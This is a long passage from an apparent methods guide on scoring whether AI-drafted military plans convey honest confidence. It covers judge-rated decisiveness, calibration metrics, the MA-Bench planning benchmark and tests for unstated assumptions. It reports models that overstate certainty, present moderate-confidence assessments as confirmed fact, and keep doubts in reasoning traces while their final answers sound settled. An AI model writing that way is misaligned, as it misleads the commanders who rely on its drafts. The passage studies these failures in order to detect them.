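The judge is less reliable on long texts than on short ones. Liu and colleagues rewrote 300 short trivia answers to include a hedge, then compared the judge's ratings of those hedges with people's. The correlation was 0.665, up from 0.210 with an earlier prompt from 2024. Gani and colleagues repeated the test with a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got 0.884. On 759 longer texts that people had rated for assertiveness, the same judge's correlation with human ratings was 0.629. Squaring these last two correlations shows that the judge's ratings account for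 about 78 percent of the variation in human ratings for the short texts, but only about 40 percent for the long ones, which are closer to a commander's estimate.

Even the 0.884 is slightly too high, because the judge's prompt ranks several of the phrases in the test, for instance placing "almost certain" above "very good chance". Every short test sentence also contained a hedge, so the test didn't compare the rating of 1.0 for a bare assertion with any reader's judgment. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024), the source of the ratings for the longer texts, also reports a survey of 467 people in the United States about how assertive texts sounded to them. Nobody appears to have run a similar survey on military prose.

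Small changes in the setup can also have large effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper judge, had a correlation of 0.436 on the short texts when it rated them one at a time and 0.827 when it rated them in batches of twenty. Newer judges are not reliably better. When Liu and Cohan compared eight judges on the long texts, the old Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest correlation, 0.680, while GPT-5 had 0.554. Anyone comparing two drafts should therefore use the same judge, prompt and batch size for both.

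Researchers also share prompts, so a fault in one can affect several studies. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses the prompt from *MetaFaith*. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) instead asks the judge what probability, from 0 to 100, the writer would give the statement of being true, given the hedges. This question seems better for planning documents because a scorer can compare the answer directly with the probabilities that a reader panel infers.

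### Comparing the wording with the model's confidence

Measuring faithful calibration also requires the model's own confidence, $C$. To estimate $C$ for a statement, Liu and colleagues give the model the same request another 20 times and have a judge check each new response against the statement. A response that supports the statement scores 0, one that contradicts it scores 1, and one that doesn't settle the matter scores 0.5. Writing $x_k$ for the score of response $k$ out of $K$,

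$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k .$$

So $C$ is one minus the share of samples that contradict the statement, where a sample that neither supports nor contradicts it counts as half a contradiction. Checking for contradictions is much easier than rating tone. Liu and Cohan compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 300 examples and found 98 percent agreement.

Faithfulness is then

$$F = 1 - |D - C| .$$

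Take "The militia will not interfere" from the evacuation draft. Suppose the model drafts the plan 20 more times from the same packet. In 11 drafts the militia stays out of the way, in 5 it interferes, and 4 don't mention it. Then

$$C = 1 - \frac{5 + 4 \times 0.5}{20} = 0.65 .$$

The sentence is flat, so $D$ is about 1.0, and

$$F = 1 - |1.0 - 0.65| = 0.65 .$$

Because $F$ ignores the sign of the difference, a heavily hedged sentence with $D = 0.30$ and $C = 0.65$ would also score 0.65. Reporting $D - C$ is more useful for finding overconfidence, since it is +0.35 for the militia sentence and −0.35 for the hedged one.

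If an editor changes the sentence to "The militia will probably not interfere", the scorer should express both the rating and $C$ as the chance of interference. The judge's average rating for "probably not" is 0.33, which is already the chance that the event *does* happen. Eleven drafts now contradict the statement and four are silent, so $C = 1 - 13/20 = 0.35$, and $F = 1 - |0.33 - 0.35| = 0.98$. Comparing 0.33 with the old $C$ of 0.65 would give $F = 0.68$, hardly better than before, and miss a clear improvement in the wording.

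The prompt's own examples contain this mistake. In one of them, there is "little chance" that anyone other than a certain novelist directed a film, which means the novelist almost certainly did, but the example is scored 0.129. A judge that learned from it could rate "there is little chance that anything but a storm will close the port" as unassertive. Rewriting each sentence as a plain statement of an event before asking for a rating, as the template in the previous section does, avoids most of this problem.

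### Averaging across confidence levels

Averaging $F$ over all the statements can give a misleading score for a document or a model. Suppose a model writes 100 flat statements, so that $D = 1$ and $F = C$ for each. Its confidence is high for 90 of them ($C = 0.95$) and low for the other 10 ($C = 0.35$). The average faithfulness is 0.89, which looks excellent even though the model never adjusts its wording.

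Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a measure that deals with this, cMFG, short for conditional mean faithfulness gap. (Despite the name, higher is better.) It groups responses by confidence, averages faithfulness within each group, and then averages the groups with equal weight. In the example, the two groups score 0.95 and 0.35, so their average is 0.65, and the ten doubtful statements count as much as the ninety safe ones. With groups covering the whole range from 0 to 1, a model that is always flat scores

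$$\int_0^1 \big(1 - |1 - c|\big)\,dc = \int_0^1 c\,dc = 0.5 .$$

The models tested in 2024 scored close to 0.5 when they had no special instructions, because they didn't express any uncertainty at all.

Liu and Cohan describe 0.5 as the score when wording is unrelated to confidence. That is right for a model that always states things flatly. But if a model always wrote "the chances are about even", its wording would also be unrelated to its confidence, and it would score 0.75, since the average distance between 0.5 and a number spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.25. So a rise in cMFG from 0.5 to 0.7 might mean that the model has learned to hedge when its confidence is low, or only that it now hedges everywhere. The correlation between $D$ and $C$ would distinguish the two, and anyone reporting cMFG for planning drafts should report that correlation as well.

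### Three estimates of one text

So far $C$ has come from repeated sampling, but there are other ways to estimate a model's confidence. Gani and colleagues (June 2026) compared three of them on seven models and five datasets, covering olympiad mathematics, graduate-level science, expert exam questions, legal reasoning and short mystery-like stories. Most of the models were reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and the researchers scored the steps of that reasoning.

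One of their estimators, RCC, uses the model's internal activations and carries doubt forward from earlier steps. Another, DeepConf, measures how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few likely next words. The third is sampling, which the researchers had to adapt because two long chains of reasoning about the same problem may have no steps in common. In their version, *prefix-conditioned sampling*, they kept the original question and all the steps before the one being tested, had the model continue 10 times, and measured the share of continuations that were consistent with the original step. To limit computation, they tested at most 20 steps in each chain, always including the first and the last.

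They also changed cMFG, because a model whose confidence never falls below 0.6 leaves the lower groups empty, which distorts the average. Their version, cMFG*, covers only the range of confidence that a model shows. Of the two models they studied most closely, DeepSeek-R1-8B had average scores of 0.66 with sampling, 0.77 with RCC, and 0.78 with DeepConf, while QwQ-32B had 0.67, 0.73, and 0.76.

These scores look moderate, but narrowing the range also makes high scores easier to get. If confidence runs evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, a model whose wording is always rated 0.8 scores 0.9. The correlations are more informative. Across whole workings, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf's estimate of confidence and only 0.10 with the sampling estimate. Going by the sampling estimate, a reader could learn almost nothing from decisive wording about whether the model would take the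 same steps again.

The confidence estimators can disagree about the same text. In one legal example, QwQ-32B's reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.565. RCC estimated the model's confidence at 0.726, DeepConf at 0.676 and sampling at 0.880, giving faithfulness scores of 0.747, 0.870 and 0.615 respectively. A report that a draft is "87 percent faithful" therefore means little unless it names the estimator. A headquarters using a commercial chatbot will often have to use sampling, because the other two need access to the model's internals or its word probabilities.

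The models' wording also poorly reflected how hard the questions were. DeepSeek-R1-8B got 76 percent of the legal questions and 6 percent of the expert exam questions right, but its average decisiveness was almost the same on both (0.67 and 0.68). Measured by RCC, models sounded less sure than they were in 65 percent of examples and more sure in 27 percent, while measured by sampling, the two were about equally common. Reasoning models often write "wait" and "maybe" in their workings, and training a model to reason this way made it sound less sure without making it less confident.

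That result may not carry over to planning drafts, because a commander reads the finished product and not the model's reasoning trace. In the legal example, QwQ-32B wrote in its trace that it was "uncertain because the absence of prior case details makes it speculative", but its final answer had a much more settled tone. If the same happens when a model drafts a plan, its doubts will stay in the trace, which nobody forwards. The models in the study are also mostly from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The disagreement between estimators is a measurement problem and will probably persist with newer models.

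### Whether a model's hedges keep their meaning

A model might use "likely" differently from people but always in the same way. A headquarters could then learn what the model means by it, as a commander learns that a certain intelligence officer's "possible" means "I'd bet on it". Liu and Cohan (May 2026) tested whether models are this consistent, using 13 models and 11 datasets, mostly of factual questions, science and reasoning. For each model and phrase, they averaged the sampling-based confidence of every sentence that contained the phrase, treating the absence of any hedge as a phrase too. They then used seven measures to assess how stable these averages were.

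Within one dataset, the averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with errors of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. On a different dataset, the errors grew to between 0.12 and 0.29, and GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A phrase guide built from trivia questions would therefore be unsafe to use for an evacuation plan, and one built from logistics estimates might be unsafe to use for intelligence estimates.

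Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of that agreement came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation across datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. A hedge in a model's draft is worth a staff officer's notice, but the choice between "likely" and "probably" may mean very little. The answers in this study were at most a few sentences long, and the models were told to hedge whenever they were uncertain, so the study doesn't show how often they would hedge in a plan without being asked.

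In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (July 2026), Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil tested how nine models put probabilities into words. They supplied the probabilities, so they did not have to estimate what the models believed. Each prompt contained 100 simulated probability estimates for an event, and the model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. The study used 100 underlying distributions and six settings, including floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations. The researchers ran every combination at ten temperatures, which control how random a model's choices are, and repeated each run ten times.

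The strongest model, GPT-5.4, always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Its calibration score, which measures whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, was 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood and 0.37 for certainty. No model scored above 0.40 for certainty. Most models used "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the data, and giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help.

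The gap matters for plans because a 70 percent chance that the port stays open might rest on ten fresh reports or on one rumor, and the commander needs to know which. Still, 0.37 probably makes the models look worse than they are. The score includes a penalty for phrases that a model never uses, and measuring uncertainty by variance instead raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57. The test also covered a narrow range. Even the vaguest distributions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so it was not unreasonable for a model to call nearly all of them "somewhat certain". Conflicting reports about a militia would produce a much wider spread than any the study tested.

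### Where the ratings fail for plans

None of these studies used staff documents. Their texts are mostly answers to questions, where the claim is usually in one sentence and any hedge is next to it. In a plan, the word "unconfirmed" may be in a table two pages before the sentence it qualifies.

A worse problem is that a perfectly faithful sentence can still misrepresent the packet. If all 20 new drafts turn the two-day-old report into "The port is open", then $C$, $D$ and $F$ all equal 1. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes", because the model is confident and its wording conveys that correctly. For example, in one of Gani and colleagues' stories, someone moves a logbook to the cockpit, and models are asked where another character, Charles, would look for it. QwQ-32B wrongly chose the cockpit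 after three short steps, with a sampling confidence of 1.000. DeepSeek-R1-8B took 147 steps to reach the right answer, with a confidence of 0.535.

Genre could mislead the judge too. Military writers habitually use short declarative sentences, so commanders may discount the tone. A judge trained mostly on other kinds of text might rate every line of an estimate at 1.0, which would make the draft look alarming without helping anyone find the worst sentence. It would also rate an order at 1.0, so the scorer has to remove orders first.

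The prompt is even less suitable for scoring admissions of ignorance. It assigns 1.0 to the reply "not enough information" because it counts any answer that avoids the question as fully decisive. That may be reasonable in a quiz, but in a running estimate, "there is not enough information to judge the militia's intentions" could be the most honest answer the staff can give. An automated score that treated this sentence as maximally assertive would push them to delete it.

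Tone ratings assess only what the draft contains, so deleting sentences can raise a score. Removing the militia sentence, which has an $F$ of 0.65, would raise the draft's average faithfulness but leave the commander knowing less. The missing airfield option doesn't affect the rating. Tone ratings therefore need separate checks for assumptions, facts and branches.

### A check that changes only the wording

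Before relying on a judge for planning prose, a headquarters could test it on pairs of passages that make the same claim about the same situation in different words. No published study has tried this proposed test on plans. The judge should give the two passages different ratings in some pairs and the same rating in others.

| Passages | Difference | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| "The port is open." / "The port is probably open." | One hedge | Clearly lower for the hedged version |
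| "The port is open." / "Port status: open." | Format only | No change |
| "The militia will probably not interfere." / "The militia probably will stay out of the way." | Negative or positive phrasing | No change, once both ratings refer to the same event |
| "Buses will probably carry evacuees to the pier." / "Host-nation lift will probably move evacuees to the embarkation point." | Plain or military vocabulary | No change |

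"The port was open two days ago, according to one report" does not belong in the table, even though it is the best way for a staff officer to report this. It adds a time and a source, so a lower rating could reflect those facts rather than the tone.

Twenty or thirty such pairs, built from past exercises, would probably be enough to expose a serious fault. The judge should rate the passages in random order, in batches of the same size as in normal use. A panel of staff officers should state the probabilities they infer from the same passages. No officer should see both halves of a pair, because anyone who does will notice what changed and may answer accordingly.

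A language model can write the pairs quickly, but a person should check each one for accidental changes in meaning. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compares model and human checkers on BLiMP, a large set of English sentence pairs for testing grammar. The models caught between 9 and 20 percent of the pairs that had a problem, while a single human judge caught 47 percent. The models still agreed with the human majority on about 94 to 95 percent of all pairs, because only 5.5 percent had a problem.

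The size of the shifts in rating shows whether the judge is usable. Adding "probably" to a flat sentence should lower the rating by about 0.3. If changing "The port is open" to "Port status: open" changes the rating by a similar amount, the judge is rating the format, and the headquarters should return to human readers for that kind of document. If the judge ranks the passages in the same order as the officers but gives flat sentences 1.0 where the officers infer 0.9, the scorer can keep the judge and use 0.9 for flat sentences.

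## Checking for unstated assumptions and overstated facts

Tone ratings don't account for the source packet, so someone also has to read the draft and the packet side by side. A plan can depend on conditions that the draft never mentions, so checking only the draft's sentences isn't enough.

### Tracing the draft to the packet

The following procedure is a proposal. A scorer can carry it out with only the draft and the packet.

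1. For each assertion in the draft, find the passages in the packet that bear on it, including any that count against it.
2. Record how certain those passages are: their dates, the number of independent sources, any label such as "moderate confidence", and any conflict between them.
3. List every condition that the draft's conclusion needs, whether or not the draft mentions it.
4. Mark each condition as stated, unstated or contradicted.

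A condition is *stated* if the draft tells the reader that the plan depends on it. It is *unstated* if the plan needs it but the reader can't see that, either because the draft leaves it out or because the draft presents it as a plain fact. It is *contradicted* if the packet contains a credible report against it, however the draft words it. The evacuation draft comes out like this:

| Condition the plan needs | Wording in the draft | Evidence in the packet | Mark |
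|---|---|---|---|
| The port stays open until the last ship leaves | "The port is open" | One report, two days old | Unstated |
| The host-nation buses run | "Host-nation buses carry evacuees to the pier" | A contract still under negotiation | Unstated |
| The militia stays out of the way | "The militia will not interfere" | Two conflicting reports | Contradicted |
| Enough ships are in place | None | None | Unstated |

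The first three rows also contain overstated facts. Besides its use in scoring, the table could supply questions for a liaison and reconnaissance team, which NATO wants headquarters to send into the area early where possible, partly to confirm key assumptions.

The scorer should trace each assertion back to the packet, not to the last staff product that repeated it. A commander's estimate is often rewritten from a comparison that was itself rewritten from a running estimate, and language models tend to make claims firmer as they rewrite them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or simplify single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Depending on the model and the task, 12.5 to 75.3 percent of the rewrites changed how certain the sentence sounded, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to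 lower it. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the model's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

The changes can also build up. One Claude 4.5 model made 20 percent of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. Telling the models to preserve certainty helped but did not solve the problem. The models were mostly small and none of the text was military, so a headquarters shouldn't expect the same percentages, but added certainty is the kind of error that matters for plans.

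Belem and colleagues also developed a comparison that could screen a long draft for overstated facts. A judge model receives the original sentence and the rewrite, unlabeled, and rates which is more certain on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the order swapped, and if the two ratings favor different sentences, the pair counts as a tie. The researchers compared pairs because earlier tools that scored one text at a time gave nearly everything a high score.

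Human raters agreed only weakly on this task, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual rater. That is good enough to pick out sentences for an officer to review, but not to settle whether a sentence is overstated. The researchers validated the comparison only for pairs that make the same claim, so it suits the port, where the packet has one report and the draft has one sentence, better than the militia, where the packet's two reports support opposite conclusions.

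### Finding the assumptions that carry the plan

A plan depends on more conditions than anyone could list, so a scorer needs a way to decide which ones matter. RAND, a US research institute, developed a method for this. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets it out in five steps for US Army planners. A scorer mainly needs the first two, which are to identify the plan's important assumptions and find the vulnerable ones. The other three are to choose warning signs to watch for, act to keep the assumptions true, and prepare for their failure.

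An assumption is *important*, in their definition, if its negation would significantly change the plan. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. The Army expected to fight alongside other nations' forces and had spent heavily to prepare for it, but this assumption was not important because the Army's operating concept would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. The concept also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, which was an important assumption because the concept would have had serious problems if they weren't.

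An assumption is *vulnerable* if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaces "important" with "load-bearing" and recommends concentrating on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. For example, a plan to evacuate by sea within three days depends on the tides continuing and the port staying usable. Both assumptions are load-bearing, but only the one about the port is vulnerable, because a plausible event could close the port in that time and none could stop the tides.

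Dewar and colleagues left truth out of their definition of an assumption because people argue about which assertions are facts. They class "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as a judgment, though it reads like a fact, because analysts arrived at the number by indirect measurement. They were most worried about judgments that an organization has "ossified into 'facts'", since nobody thinks to question them. A scorer can likewise treat "The port is open" as a judgment.

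The assumptions that matter most to a plan may be ones it doesn't list. When the RAND team studied a draft Army operating concept, it agreed with the concept's developers on 23 underlying assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. Among the examples in the team's report, only the implicit ones arguably passed the test of importance. It is therefore still worth searching for unstated assumptions when a model's draft includes a paragraph headed "Assumptions".

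To find implicit assumptions, Dewar and colleagues recommend asking what would have to be true for each of the plan's choices to be right. COA 1 moves people by sea, which makes sense if the port works, the route to the pier is passable and ships are close by. A promise to "conduct the evacuation safely" reveals much less, because any headquarters would make it. They also look for missing discussion. If a plan relies on something throughout but never considers what to do without it, the planners have probably assumed it.

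The plan itself can create new assumptions. In Dewar's example, a company responds to a competitor's cheaper factory by building a novel one. The company then depends on equipment deliveries and stable interest rates, which were not part of the original problem. Likewise, using buses for the evacuation puts slow convoys full of civilians on a road that a militia could block. An intelligence report written before anyone thought of buses would not cover that risk.

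It also helps to bring in someone new. Dewar suggests showing an outsider the list of assumptions and saying that these are all the load-bearing ones the planners could think of, which invites the outsider to add an obvious one they missed. This matters more than usual with a model's draft. The RAND team could interview the people who had written the Army concept. A staff officer can ask a model what it assumed, and the answer may be useful, but it is generated after the draft and may not reflect what shaped it.

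The evidence that the method works comes mostly from its developers' experience. Dewar concedes that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented, and reports that a typical application finds one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Still, the test of importance takes little effort to apply when scoring a draft. The scorer supposes a condition is false and asks whether the plan would have to change. Keeping a condition that turns out not to matter only adds a row to the table.

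In the evacuation, all four conditions are load-bearing. Suppose the navy now confirms that the ships are anchored offshore with enough room for everyone. That condition is then no longer vulnerable in practice, but the ones about the port, the buses and the militia still are.

### How much the packet supports

Planners can now estimate how likely each remaining condition is. They should have read the packet but not the draft, because confident wording could pull their estimates upward. Suppose they put the chance that the port stays open at 0.85. If it does, they put the chance that the buses run at 0.80. If both of those hold, they put the chance that the militia doesn't interfere at 0.80. COA 1 needs all three, so

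$$P(\text{all three hold}) = 0.85 \times 0.80 \times 0.80 = 0.544 .$$

The packet therefore supports about a 54 percent chance that COA 1 will work, whereas readers of the draft inferred 90 percent.

The calculation doesn't require the conditions to be independent, because each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The questions therefore need to state those conditions. For example, the militia may be more likely to act when there are convoys to stop, so planners should estimate how likely it is to act if the buses are running.

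None of the three estimates looks alarming, so a staff officer who glanced at them might call the plan about 80 percent likely to succeed. To justify 90 percent, each condition would need a probability of about 0.965, far more than a two-day-old report, an unsigned contract and two conflicting reports can support.

The figure of 0.544 still depends on the planners' judgment. If they decided that two conflicting reports left the militia at 0.50, the support would fall to 0.34. If they raised all three estimates by 0.05, it would rise to 0.65. As with the reader panel, the scorer should ask several planners separately and report the range. In this example, the draft would look overconfident at any value from 0.34 to 0.65.

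Multiplying is correct only for conditions that the plan can't do without, because including any others makes the support look lower than it is. If army trucks could replace the buses, the plan could still work if the contract failed, and the scorer should estimate the chance that some form of transport works. The draft mentions no trucks. Leaving out a necessary condition makes the support look higher than it is.

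### How MA-Bench tests a planning brief

All of this depends on the scorer noticing the right conditions. For *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) had experts list in advance what a good brief should contain, then tested twenty language models against that list. The benchmark covers *mission analysis*, the planning stage in which a staff works out the problem before anyone develops a COA. If the staff overstates a fact at this stage, the overstatement can go into every COA that follows.

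Each of the ten scenarios has a synthetic packet of ten to twelve documents, including intelligence summaries, lists of forces, legal annexes and the commander's initial guidance. The packets run from about 36,000 to 243,000 characters and use real places and governments in invented crises. The experts made them incomplete on purpose. Some reports are marked as unconfirmed, and some figures differ between sources.

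The model receives the whole packet and must write a brief of at most 3,000 words covering twelve topics. The instructions require it to distinguish assumptions sharply from facts, add nothing that the documents don't support, and either state any gap openly or fill it with a labeled assumption. Some models overstated facts despite these instructions.

Experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail items for the ten scenarios. Each item has a *grounding tier*, which records where the answer comes from. A "stated" item tests whether the brief mentions a fact given outright in the packet, such as the President's declaration of a no-fly zone in a scenario about Cuba. "Synthesized" items require combining several facts. "Inferred" items require a judgment that isn't in any document, such as recognizing that planning for regime change could undermine a mission to protect civilians.

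Most items are positive and describe something the brief should contain. The other 157 are negative and describe a specific mistake. One of these fits the definition of an overstated fact almost exactly. In a scenario called Jagged Anvil, the intelligence summary attributes something to an Iranian proxy with moderate confidence and makes clear that this is an assessment, not a finding. The negative item applies if the brief treats the attribution "as confirmed fact rather than a moderate-confidence assessment", and it carries the heaviest penalty in the benchmark.

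The positive items carry weights of 9, 5 or 2, depending on how important they are, and the negative items carry penalties of 5 or 9. If $P$ is the set of positive items and $N$ the set of negative items, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} w_i s_i - \sum_{j \in N} |w_j| m_j}{\sum_{i \in P} w_i},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the brief satisfies item $i$, and $m_j$ is 1 if it makes wrong move $j$. A perfect brief scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. In the worked example from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, the items have weights of +9, +5, +2 and −9. A brief that satisfies the first two and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.875. One that satisfies all three but makes the mistake scores 7/16, or 0.44. One that only makes the mistake scores −0.56.

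A headquarters could write a small list of this kind for the evacuation. Suppose it gives 9 points for reporting that the accounts of the militia conflict, 5 for mentioning that the port report is two days old and 5 for mentioning that the bus contract is unsigned. It deducts 9 for treating the militia's restraint as settled and 5 for treating the port as confirmed open. The draft earns nothing and makes both mistakes:

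$$S = \frac{0 - 9 - 5}{19} = -0.74 .$$

Deleting the militia sentence would raise the score to −0.26, because the draft would contain one fewer wrong move but still leave out the conflict. Replacing the sentence with an honest account of the two reports would raise the score to 0.21. Deletion would also improve a tone rating, but this score increases much more when the sentence is corrected.

The grader is another language model, GPT-5.6. It is given the items and the brief but not the packet, because each item includes the correct answer and its source. It lists the items that the brief fails, with evidence and a reason for each. Anyone who reuses its instructions to score certainty should change the line that tells it not to reward "partial or hedged coverage". The line is about answers that leave out a required element, but a grader could take it as a reason to fail an honest hedge.

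### What the models got wrong

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right, including credit for wrong moves it avoided, and satisfied 59 percent of the positive items. Its weighted score was 0.574, compared with 0.302 for the lowest-scoring model, Gemma 4 31B. Across five models, raising reasoning effort from low to high changed the score by at most 0.08 and sometimes lowered it.

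Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues pooled the detailed results for sixteen of the twenty models, leaving out four included mainly to compare versions within a family. The models did worse the further an answer was from the text of the packet.

| Items | Result |
|---|---|
| Positive, stated in one document | 58.1% passed |
| Positive, synthesized from several facts | 49.0% passed |
| Positive, inferred | 33.4% passed |
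| Positive, about assumptions | 42.3% passed |
| Negative, about assumptions | Mistake made on 29.3% of opportunities |
| Negative, about known facts | Mistake made on 44.4% of opportunities |

Models thus missed more than half of what the experts wanted to see about assumptions. The known-facts section of a brief should contain only what the staff can rely on, yet it had one of the highest rates of wrong moves. These figures suggest that a scorer should check the plainest sentences in a draft before the ones that sound speculative.

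A keyword search of the judge's explanations classed 60.2 percent of the failures on positive items as omissions and only 1.6 percent as incorrect or unsupported content, with about 28 percent left unclassified. This is partly due to the design, since an item that tests whether a brief contains something will usually fail because that content is missing. But a scorer still has to work from a list of what the plan needs, because reading the draft for errors would miss most of these failures.

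Checking the citations would also miss many of them. In the Cuba scenario, one table names seven governments that offered help or agreed to take in refugees. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited that passage three times but referred only to "willing regional partners". A scorer following the tracing procedure should therefore compare each cited passage with what the draft took from it, as well as confirm that the cited paragraph exists.

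### How far to trust the numbers

The 44.4 percent figure covers 702 opportunities, but these come from only 13 different items, because each scenario supplied 54 briefs. Some of those items may not be overstated facts, since a brief can make other kinds of errors about known facts. Quoting the figure as the rate at which models turn rumors into facts would be a mistake.

Experts also disagree about what counts as a failure. Four planners with formal training in joint planning graded the same 190 items, and their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The judge had a kappa of 0.54 with the planners' majority view, and adding it to the panel as a fifth grader left agreement almost unchanged at 0.41. The judge therefore agrees with the planners about as well as they agree with each other.

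Agreement was lower on wrong moves. The judge's kappa with the expert majority was 0.37 for less serious mistakes and 0.21 for critical ones. In the 22 verdicts about critical mistakes, the experts apparently found the mistake about 9 percent of the time and the judge about 45 percent. If the judge is that much stricter, the reported rates of wrong moves are too high.

Confusing instructions may explain part of the gap. For a negative item, "pass" meant that the mistake was present, and thirteen such items were worded the wrong way round when the experts graded them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues corrected the wording before grading the models, which should have made the final verdicts more reliable, but the experts' check came before the correction.

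The benchmark has no human baseline. The planners graded briefs written by models but wrote none themselves, because a real brief takes a planning team a week or more. A score of 62 percent might or might not be far below what a competent staff would achieve in 3,000 words. The length limit accounts for some of the omissions. Without the limit, the average score rose by 0.098, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.699.

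Employees of Scale AI and Data Machines wrote the benchmark, and Scale AI has a commercial interest in its results. *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, a Scale AI sales page, offers "Agentic War & Mission Planning" software that generates COAs and is supposed to make mission analysis 36 percent faster. The page also warns that commercial models produce plausible but wrong answers and lack training on military doctrine, and low scores for general-purpose models support that sales pitch. The results shouldn't be dismissed, since the team released the packets, items, prompts, briefs and verdicts, and a judge from Google ranked the models in nearly the same order. But someone without a commercial interest should repeat the expert study.

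MA-Bench's main limitation for measuring implied certainty is that it grades the determinations in a brief and not its prose. It can penalize a brief for treating an assessment as confirmed, but it can't distinguish "The port is probably open" from "The port is almost certainly open", and it doesn't estimate the probability a reader would infer from either.

The overall score also gives little weight to overstatement. Across the ten scenarios, the positive items are worth 7,196 points and the negative items only 1,085, so a model that made every listed mistake would lose about 0.15 from its score. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 scored almost the same, 0.485 and 0.481, but Astra made 3.1 wrong moves per brief and Kimi made 5.0. Anyone using this kind of score to check for overconfidence should report the wrong moves separately.

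### Removing a report to see whether the wording changes

If the headquarters can run the model itself, it can test directly whether the draft's certainty comes from the packet. It can remove or weaken one report, have the model write the plan again, and check whether the wording changes. This test is a proposal, and nobody appears to have published a version of it for planning drafts.

| Change to the evacuation packet | Expected change in the draft |
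|---|---|
| Delete the report that the port is open | The port becomes an open question or a labeled assumption |
| Change the date of the port report from two days ago to this morning | Firmer wording about the port |
| Delete the report that the militia will interfere | Firmer wording about the militia, though still based on one report |
| Change the headquarters' mailing address | None |

One pair of drafts isn't enough evidence, because a model's wording varies from run to run anyway. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, tried to automate COA development with a commercial platform from Palantir, and inconsistent output was one of the problems they found. Ten drafts from each version of the packet would be a reasonable start. Comparing the drafts before and after the change of mailing address shows how much the wording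 varies when nothing relevant has changed.

Suppose that "The port is open", or an equally unhedged sentence, appears in nine of the ten drafts from the original packet, in nine after the change of address, and in eight after the port report is removed. The model is evidently not basing the sentence on the report. It may be relying on what is usually true of ports. If removing the report instead cuts the count from nine to one, the model is using the report, but nine unhedged sentences out of ten would still be too many for a single report from two days ago. The test shows whether the wording responds to the evidence, not whether it expresses the right level of confidence. A model that writes "the port may be open" every time would also show no change.

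The tester has to check the rest of the packet for other evidence of the deleted fact. If a shipping schedule lists arrivals for tomorrow, for example, the model can reasonably infer that the port is open without the deleted report, and unchanged wording would be correct. The tester should also renumber the documents so that a gap doesn't reveal the deletion. MA-Bench packets would be convenient for a first trial because every item cites its source, so the tester knows which passage to change.

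When the report is missing, some drafts will not mention the port at all. The tester should count these separately. They no longer present an assumption about the port as fact, but the plan still needs the port, so the assumption is now unstated.

For the evacuation, deleting the report that the militia will interfere is probably the most revealing change. The draft should express noticeably less confidence with that report in the packet than without it. If the model writes "The militia will not interfere" in both cases, the report had no effect on the sentence.

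## Checking for missing branches

The evacuation draft could leave a commander too confident even if every sentence in it were true. To judge how likely COA 1 is to fail, a reader has to think of ways it could fail, and the draft suggests none. If the reader can think of few, failure will seem unlikely.

### What people miss in a shortened list

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978 on how well people notice omissions. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

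Some students saw the full tree, while others saw it with three of the named branches removed and were told only that the remaining categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". To allow for what was missing, the second group should have moved the removed branches' share into "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

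| Group and branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", shortened tree | "Other", if fully adjusted | Part of the missing share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students; battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
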